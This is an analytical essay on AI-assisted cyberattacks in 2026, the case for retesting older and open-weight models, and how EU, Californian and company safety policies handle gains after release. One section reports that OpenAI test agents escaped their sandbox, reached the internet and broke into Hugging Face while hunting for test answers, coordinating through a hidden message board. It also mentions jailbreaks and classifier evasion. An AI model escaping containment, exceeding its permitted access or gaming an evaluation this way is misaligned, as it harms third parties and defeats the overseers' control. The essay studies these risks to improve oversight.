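The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security tools and wrote the software, or scaffold, that connected those tools to the model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compare the group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 hacking techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's top risk score to the scaffold, which let the model link those techniques into a whole operation. This is good real-world support for the whole-system view.

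### What attackers used in 2026

That way of working spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic adds that anyone can now download free hacking frameworks that reproduce much of the same scaffold.

Some of the attacks did a lot of damage. One operator, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters breached a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing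 nearly all the work.

All of these hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. That could mean that the danger lies below the frontier, or that attackers couldn't use the stronger models. Fable 5 went on general sale only in June, so most attackers could not have used it for the first six months of the period, and its safeguards may have blocked them after that. The Opus line also included Anthropic's best generally available models for much of the period. Anthropic names only the model family, so readers can't tell whether an attacker used a year-old model or one released the previous week.

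The study by Guru and colleagues also did not sort attacks by the age of the model. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted them by technique and risk. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 69% getting help building tools. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

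Investigators have also named open-weight models in 2026. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold. The agent chose known flaws and tried to exploit three of them by itself, but the targets' settings blocked every attempt. Working by hand, the hacker stole data through one flaw and ran commands through another, but did not fully compromise any intended target. He had also set up four other families of Chinese models and tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An attacker who tries this many models is likely to switch to a better one when it appears.

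A second group of attackers used open and closed models together. The security company Hunt.io found 13 servers holding the group's logs, exploit scripts and code stolen from victims. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the group used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro for tasks that included reworking exploits and writing phishing pages. It breached government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. Hunt.io found the servers in June, when DeepSeek V4-Pro was only a few months old, so this case is evidence about recent open-weight models, not old ones.

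Claims about larger effects are harder to assess. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. China's hackers were automating their work long before they began using AI. Lee's *Dark models* (2026) describes a scanning platform that human engineers built for a Chinese contractor, whose group operated from 2018 until June 2026.

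### Black October

The disclosures that people called Black October came within days of each other in the second half of October 2026. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, a software developer's account of that week, Silcock (2026) explains that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, each found the pair and built exploits with the help of the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

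AI's part in the discovery is therefore well established, though it was not necessarily the first to find the flaws. A security audit had already reported one of them in 2024, and PHP's developers did not fix it, partly because no one could work out how to exploit it. The missing skill was exploitation, where frontier models have had their clearest lead. Testers could give older models the audit's description in an isolated setting to see which of them could have turned it into an attack, and when.

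Human mistakes made the episode worse. News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and PHP's maintainers released it a day early. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock thinks defenders should now assume that an exploit exists as soon as anyone announces a security fix, because models can work out the exploit from the changed code. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports that advice.

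The evidence that attackers used AI is weaker. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) covers an investigation by Dream, an Israeli security company. Dream found that a suspected China-linked attacker had taken full control of 25 servers in four countries, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attacker's infrastructure contained Claude Code, nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested AI help, and a hacking tool configured to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. AI probably helped with some part of the attack, but these findings don't show which model, if any, the attacker used for the exploit, or whether the attacker needed one.

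Early conclusions about such attacks can also be wrong. Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell and reported signs of an AI agent, including commands that labelled their output in a way a model could easily read. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) notes that Unit 42 then withdrew the link to PHP2Shell because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. Unit 42 did not withdraw the claim about an agent, but ordinary scripts can label their output too.

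Other events of those weeks are even weaker evidence about AI. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, that affected 12 years of releases. Its age shows how much human reviewers had missed, whatever tool found it. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers exploited another GitLab flaw against the operating system project Alpine Linux. The attack did real harm, but we can't tell from it alone whether the attackers used a model. Hackers may also have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though Lambert cautions that the industry was a frequent victim long before AI.

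The 25 compromised servers show that PHP2Shell worked under realistic conditions. Some sceptics had doubted this because models often produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic ones. To establish the broader claim that AI caused Black October, researchers would need to tally how people found each flaw and what attackers then did with it.

### The model that broke into Hugging Face

One of the most serious AI-run intrusions of 2026 came in July, from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

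No person had told the agents to break out. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, explain that the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the alert that exposed the full intrusion came on July 19.

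This incident is a strong case for watching the newest models first. An internal research model did most of the damage, and paying more attention to older or open-weight models would not have prevented it. Nor would release screening, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. The incident supports overseeing models during training and internal testing.

The incident also offers some support for the whole-system view. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part: its agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI reports that the incident was driven by agents using unusually large amounts of reasoning, and that sharing discoveries let them achieve well beyond what any one agent might have alone. More reasoning and sharing are both ways to get more from the same weights. OpenAI also expects that "many external models, including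 open-source ones" will soon have comparable abilities. If so, someone could one day deliberately reproduce much of the incident with a downloaded model.

### Why misuse of open-weight models is hard to see

Hugging Face detected the break-in, contained it and concluded that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI got in touch. A victim can study the commands that reached its servers, but different models can send the same commands. Whoever ran the model holds the record of which model generated the commands and what the attacker asked for.

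With a closed model, the developer holds a record of how it was used. Anthropic used such records to reconstruct the espionage campaign and estimate how much of the work its model had done, though it acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. With a downloaded model, the only record may be on the attacker's own machines. Saxe argues that fear of exposure had helped to keep attackers away from AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed this fear in June because a group could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. The number of accounts Anthropic has banned suggests that the fear was not very strong. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 cases used API keys (the codes that give a program access to a model) stolen from other companies, so the account belonged to a victim.

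Companies can monitor some uses of open-weight models. Many people use DeepSeek's models through the company's own service, which could keep logs as Anthropic does. But Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute, writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. A mention of DeepSeek in a configuration file therefore doesn't show whether the attacker ran a private copy or used a service where a company could have seen the attack and stopped it.

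Investigators have named open-weight models mostly when they obtained the attacker's files or session records, as in the Hunt.io and Dream cases. A more careful attacker would not appear in the public record. In July, attackers used up to eight agents against Taiwanese government systems over four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. Lee notes that Dream studied the tool, which combined two open-source agent frameworks, but could not determine which model it used.

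This makes counts of published cases misleading. In an invented example, attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 300 with open-weight ones. If investigators identify the model in 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public record will contain 30 closed-model cases and 6 open-weight cases. Closed models will appear to be used in five times as many attacks as open-weight ones, when they were used in a third as many. The true detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the published counts.

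### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful single figure would be the age of the model in each AI-assisted attack, meaning the date of the attack minus the model's release date. If nearly all attackers use models less than a few months old, testers can reasonably concentrate on new releases, open-weight ones included. If many successful attacks involve models more than a year old, and especially if those attacks began only after a better scaffold appeared, the charge of neglect becomes much stronger. Several kinds of evidence would help to establish this:

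- Closed-model developers could publish misuse by model version, along with how much people used each version. Fifty banned accounts mean one thing among a thousand users and another among ten million.

- Companies that host open-weight models on their servers could report misuse in the same form. This would cover attackers who rent access, though not those who run a model privately.

- Security companies could examine a random sample of break-ins for traces of AI, including those in which they find none. Published cases are usually the most striking ones. For each break-in, the investigators should record the model, the scaffold, the steps the model completed and how confident they are.

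- Researchers could repeat RAND's trial with novices using agents. They should include an older closed model, a newer one and an open-weight model, each in the same scaffold, with a chatbot group for comparison. At least 150 people in each group would reduce the margin of error for a comparison of two groups to about 11 points.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. The database would need a category for cases where the model is unknown. A rise in those cases while the other categories stayed level could be an early sign that attackers were moving to models they run themselves.

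## What laws and company policies require after release

The rules on dangerous AI only partly support the charge that oversight neglects older models. The European Union's rules and Anthropic's current policy both require developers to reconsider models already on sale, and the European rules list new tools and longer runs among the reasons to do so. California's law applies most of its duties to new or modified models. None of these rules would have required anyone to retest GPT-OSS-120b, an older open-weight model. Running inside a cheap scanner, it detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to show why Mythos Preview needed restrictions.

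The table compares four of the most detailed texts on five points.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's policy (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A release; a material change in abilities, tools or use; a serious incident; in some cases, six months passing | A new frontier model, or a substantially modified one | Every 3 to 6 months; sooner for a significantly more capable model | A new frontier model or agent; a significant change in how people can use an existing model |
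| Does it cover models already on sale? | Yes, but models from before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 | Only through the developer's general framework, unless the model changes | Yes, all publicly deployed models | Only after a change of that kind |
| Does it cover open-weight models? | Yes, if they pose systemic risk | Yes, above 10²⁶ training operations | Not addressed; Claude models are closed | Yes; publishing the weights triggers a review |
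| Must developers consider scaffolds and later gains? | Yes | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Yes, for agents and features that OpenAI adds |
| What if a released model proves more dangerous? | Add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it | Follow the framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it | Stronger safeguards, but no commitment to withdraw the model |

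### European duties that continue after release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but no Chinese company.

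CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's risk process as one for major deployment decisions, such as a new release or a significant update to an existing model. That sounds like release screening, but the Code goes further. Under the rules drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report arguing that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has good reason to think that something has seriously weakened the argument. Their examples include:

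- The model's abilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing per run.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

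The first two cover most of what the whole-system view requires. The last could apply to AISI's finding that models solved some cyber tasks only with much larger token budgets. A developer whose Model Report relied on a low token cap would have reason to check whether the report's conclusions still held.

The Code also requires developers to allow for gains that nobody has yet seen. They must test with a scaffold, tools and budget that match what likely misusers could manage, and leave a safety margin for improvements after the test. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes the resulting cycle: lighter tests at chosen trigger points, a full assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before each update of the Model Report.

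A developer must also update the report every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't changed since the last one, but this exception could let an important change go unnoticed. If someone builds a better scaffold for a fixed model, the model looks the same on the developer's servers, and the builder has no duty to tell the developer. The rule therefore works only if the developer looks for such changes.

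The Code requires monitoring after release. Suggested methods include bug bounties, user feedback, and watching software repositories and public forums. Developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. Watching repositories works for open-weight models too, since many people who build scaffolds publish them, but it will miss the scaffolds that criminals keep private and those that security companies sell.

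ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that if a review finds the risk unacceptable, signatories must put safeguards in place across the model's life. The Code also lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model as possible measures. Deadlines for serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

On paper, these duties address much of the alleged neglect, but it is harder to tell whether they work in practice. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, and developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer has updated a report because of a scaffold someone else built. A published list of updates, with the date and reason for each, would show this without revealing anything useful to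 an attacker.

### Models outside the European rules

The threshold is the largest limit on the European rules. A common approximation for the training compute C of a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Many recent open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which keeps N low. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token would need about 42 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁵ operations (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4×10¹⁰)). It can have several hundred billion parameters in all and still stay below the line.

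GPT-OSS-120b almost certainly did. According to OpenAI's model card, its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the precision developers normally use for training, an H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total can't have been much above

2.1×10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6×10²⁴ operations

Real training runs achieve well under the maximum, so the true figure is probably less than half that. The threshold counts only the computing used in training, so better scaffolds and longer runs after training will never make the model cross it.

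The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act's criteria include the model's benchmark results, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use, so a small model that became dangerous in a new scaffold could qualify. This power is European law's best provision for older open-weight models. But the Commission would first have to learn of the danger, and the model's developer would have had no duty to look for it.

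The Act's exemption for open-source models relieves developers of some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Developers who make an open-weight model above the threshold available in the EU therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones, wherever they are based. Those duties may be hard to enforce against a company with no European office.

Developers have a transition period, until August 2, 2027, to bring models on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. This covers two of the models in RAND's trial, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming they exceed the threshold. The delay exempts the oldest models for longest, the opposite of what someone worried about neglect would want. The practical effect may be small, though, because AISI's tests suggest that the oldest models gain least from longer runs, and developers will have retired many of them by 2027.

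The rules mostly don't cover changes made by people other than the original developer. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model at the threshold. The attacker in Wei and colleagues' experiment had 8 hours on one H100, or at most about 3×10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred thousand times less. The guideline is sensible because regulators can't supervise every hobbyist, but it leaves the original developer as the only party with a duty to notice what hobbyists have achieved.

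### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a higher threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning its developer does later. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to provide only a basic report.

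A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Publishing the weights counts as a release, so these rules cover open-weight models above the threshold in the same way as closed ones.

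The word "modified" matters most for models whose weights don't change. SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification. The developer's framework has to describe how the developer decides, so two companies could make the same change and disagree about whether it is substantial. Better software around unchanged weights would be hard to call a modified model, and if an outsider wrote the software, the developer has released nothing. SB 53 therefore has no clear trigger for a gain like the one Sonnet 4 got from the Incalmo scaffold.

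The law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from *internal* use of their models, normally every three months. This reporting duty would have been the relevant one for the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face. The law sets no equivalent schedule for models already in customers' hands.

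The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the espionage campaign of September 2025, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, so a similar attack would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

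The definition also addresses scaffolds. The law excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, but only "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". This test is reasonable, but Incalmo shows how hard it could be to apply. The model wrote none of the exploits, but Caldera, which had no model, made almost no progress, and on that evidence the model contributed materially.

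A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are at immediate risk. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, and learning that an old model has become more capable is not on the list. For models below the threshold, the law encourages reports but doesn't require them. A company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

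California's legislators knew about the gap and wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. But they also wanted to avoid burdening those smaller companies. Their choice was defensible in September 2025, when the best open-weight models trailed by six months or more in AISI's cyber tests and none had come close to an ability that had led a developer to restrict a model. That changed less than a year later with GLM-5.3.

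The law provides for updates, but mainly to keep up with the frontier. Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the state raised the threshold to follow the newest models, the law would stop covering some older ones just as people were building better scaffolds for them. The first public summary of incident reports is also due in January 2027, so there is little public evidence yet of how the law works in practice.

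New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will do little to change this. It takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's approach, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Anthropic groups the act with SB 53 and the EU's Code as rules that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

### Federal tests and bills

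The US government has focused on building better tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that federal agencies had until August 1, 2026, to establish a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. At the time, leading AI companies were objecting to the existing process, which was largely ad hoc.

Agencies have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a public test can leak into training data and show attackers which abilities to look for. But secrecy also prevents the public from knowing whether agencies rerun the benchmark on older models. They should rerun it, since the main cost is building the test. An agency that has paid for a realistic simulated network can test last year's best open-weight model on it for a small additional sum.

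An Axios interview shows why a single run isn't enough. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a security company that sells automated attack testing, said that its AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. Because of the training, this isn't purely a case of a fixed model improving, but it is still a useful estimate of how quickly a specialised team can overtake a published score. Slater wants new tests to measure how much effort and money an attack takes, which would also make it easier to compare an old model with a new one.

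CAISI comes closest to filling the gap for foreign models, since it tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after release. But its reports do not bind Z.ai, and CAISI has published no schedule for retesting the same weights in newer scaffolds.

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would step in:

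- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is release screening in its purest form.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see models before release and while the company is still using them. It would also make developers liable for some harm their models do without anyone intending it.
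- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

A power to block a dangerous model is much more useful before the weights are public than after, so for open-weight models all three would depend heavily on the first assessment being right. A bill could cheaply reduce that dependence by requiring the new regulator to retest a few widely used models each year, whoever made them.

### How Anthropic's retesting rule changed

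Anthropic's policy once had the trigger that advocates of the whole-system view want. The first version, from September 2023, scheduled new assessments based on both training and later improvements. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from October 2024 a comprehensive assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. The earlier interval was three months.

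The second condition used elapsed time as a crude substitute for measuring how much scaffolds and other techniques had improved, which Anthropic had no good way to do. An important advantage was that the duty to test could begin without anyone first noticing a particular scaffold.

Anthropic chose the longer interval because it found that testing every three months pushed its teams toward frequent assessments at the expense of thorough ones. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late. Some tests in that round also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model. Still, a regulator who demands very frequent retests may lower their quality.

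Anthropic was one of the first companies to adopt a numerical safety buffer. Its first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute between a tested model and a danger threshold. Within about a year, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it could not tell whether its models were within the buffer. The 2024 version of the policy replaced the fixed number with informal estimates.

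In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the trigger. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model on public sale as of a date shortly before publication. The report must give each model's test results, safeguards and remaining risk, though Anthropic can analyse similar models together. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or starts using one internally that poses much greater risks of certain kinds.

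This policy improves on the previous rule for older models because the reports cover every model on public sale until Anthropic retires it, and outsiders can read them. But the policy no longer mentions accumulated enhancements as a reason to test. It requires test results for each model but does not say that the results must be new or that testers must use current scaffolds and budgets. Anthropic could meet the wording by repeating figures from the model's launch.

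A report's cut-off date may fall up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after publication. If a powerful new scaffold appeared the day after the cut-off, about seven months could pass before Anthropic had to publish anything that took it into account. GLM-5.3 took less than seven months to roughly match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

The bigger problem for cybersecurity is that none of the policy's four capability thresholds covers hacking. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one covers the automation of research. Risk Reports must address at least these four and can add others, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to check whether an older model has reached a dangerous level of capability in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the field in which fixed models have the best-documented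 gains, and in which Anthropic has withheld a model.

Anthropic's policy also now requires less of the company after a bad result. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that pausing while others continue could leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. If a released model proves more dangerous than expected, the policy calls for Anthropic to acknowledge the risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic can still pause or withdraw a model, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

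This policy has at least produced public documents. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of one Risk Report, covering the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's interests. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. A better scaffold can weaken that argument by making a model more capable, so METR's conclusion strengthens the case for repeating the tests.

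### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 policy sets no regular schedule for assessments, but it covers more than new frontier models. Agents that substantially extend what OpenAI's systems can do also trigger an assessment, as do significant changes in how people can use an existing model, if those changes make the earlier assessment out of date. The policy gives three examples of such changes: allowing fine-tuning, adding major features and publishing the weights.

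This is a good rule for a company's own decisions. It would apply if OpenAI put an old model into a powerful new agent, but not if a security company or a criminal group did the same through OpenAI's ordinary service, since OpenAI would have changed nothing. The policy requires one review before the weights are published, which is the last point when a review can affect that decision, and sets no date for another.

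Google DeepMind's policy has moved in the same direction as Anthropic's. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The second said that monitoring after release should draw on misuse incidents, continued testing and updated threat models. Stelling and colleagues document that the third, from 2025, replaced that list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". It also replaced a commitment to update the company's safety arguments with a statement that the company "may" do so if monitoring showed the need.

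Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can weaken its public wording while its private practice stays the same or improves. DeepMind may well test its older models more thoroughly than it promises to, but outsiders can hold the company only to what it has published. A developer that already tests its old models could restore the commitment without doing any more testing.

### How twelve policies treat later gains

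Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Zero means that a policy doesn't mention the point at all, and 100% means it deals with the point in an exemplary way. The overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Two of the criteria bear directly on oversight after release:

| Company | Takes post-training enhancements into account | Commits to regular retesting |
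|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon, Cohere, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Half of the companies scored zero on enhancements, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and the median score was 5%. To score well, a policy had to explain either how testers include enhancements in their measurements, or how large a margin the company leaves for later ones and why. No policy fully explained either. Microsoft came closest to a standing rule on older models, promising to repeat its tests at least once every six months to see how much enhancements had added.

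The second column shows that regular retesting is possible. Naver, a South Korean company, promised new tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. But its policy doesn't mention enhancements, so its testers could keep the promise by running the same weights in the same scaffold four times a year and learn almost nothing. A useful rule must set a date for retesting and require testers to use the best methods available at that time.

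Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, not their practices, so a policy could earn credit for a process that works badly. Anthropic earned its perfect score for retesting with the 2025 rule, which it has since replaced. The overall scores also barely measure this subject, because the enhancements criterion makes up only 0.75% of the total (25% × 50% × 40% × 15%). A company could ignore the problem completely and hardly drop in the ranking.

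A related criterion was whether companies watch for changes outside their own models, such as better scaffolds or the falling cost of getting more out of a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. This may be the most serious weakness, because a model that is no longer being trained gains abilities mainly through such changes.

The table does not include the companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Stelling and colleagues list Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among six companies that promised a safety policy at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a policy. At the time of the study, no document gave anyone grounds to ask these companies to retest a released model.

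### What the rules would require in three cases

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, is a closed model, and its gain from Incalmo came from software that other people wrote. Of these texts, only the Code names such a gain as a reason to reassess a model, and it would apply if Sonnet 4 counts as posing systemic risk in the EU. Anthropic almost certainly knew about the gain, since it helped with the research. SB 53 would probably require nothing in response. Under Anthropic's current policy, the next Risk Report would cover Sonnet 4 if the model were still on sale, but would not have to discuss hacking. For closed models, then, the charge of neglect is weak in Europe and fairly strong in the United States.

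GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model with new weights. If it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU required a full assessment from Z.ai before release. California would require a report only above 10²⁶. Government institutes and competitors tested the model voluntarily. The criticism here is about a developer with no published policy more than about old models, and a good test at release would have been the right remedy.

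The rules do not cover a case like GPT-OSS-120b. The model was too small for either threshold, its developer had already completed a review before publishing the weights, and the scanner that made it more useful came from another company. As a result, nobody had a duty to check what the model could do with the scanner. This gap has probably done little harm so far, because finding a known flaw in one file is far from mounting an attack. But under the same rules, nobody would have to check a much more capable model either, provided its developer kept the training compute low enough.

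Assessing models based on what they can do would close that gap better than lowering the compute threshold, which would bring in hundreds of harmless models. For example, a regulator could keep a short list of the most capable open-weight models of any size and rerun a standard cyber test on them twice a year, using the best public scaffold and a budget that reflects current prices. Any model that crossed a set score would then get a full assessment. This puts the duty on the regulator, which makes sense for models whose developers are abroad, have lost interest or no longer exist.

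## What can still be done once a model is public

Retesting an old model is worth the money only if someone can act on the result. The developer of a closed model can add filters, ban users, limit access or switch the model off. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can do those things to every copy. The remaining options are to influence the next release, the companies that host the model, and the people who defend the systems it might be used to attack.

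### Filters, bans and vetted access

A developer can make a closed model safer without changing its weights. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be well short of anything dangerous. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

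A classifier that blocks malicious coding requests can also block many requests from ordinary programmers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every million coding requests are malicious, and that the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

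Safeguards of this kind can work well. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But The Next Web also reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of them when it examined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The developers of those models can at least repair the safeguards for all users at once.

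When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This makes sense only as long as Opus 4.8 can't do serious harm with such requests. If someone built a scaffold that made Opus 4.8 much better at exploiting flaws, Anthropic would be sending suspicious requests to a dangerous model. Anthropic therefore has a practical reason to retest Opus 4.8, whatever the law requires.

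Monitoring and account bans take effect only after someone has begun to misuse a model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards, a policy it says hurts it with customers. A lot of misuse can still go undetected. The hacker in Uren's example used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Neither was a frontier model by the time the case became public, but Anthropic and OpenAI could still have improved the monitoring on both.

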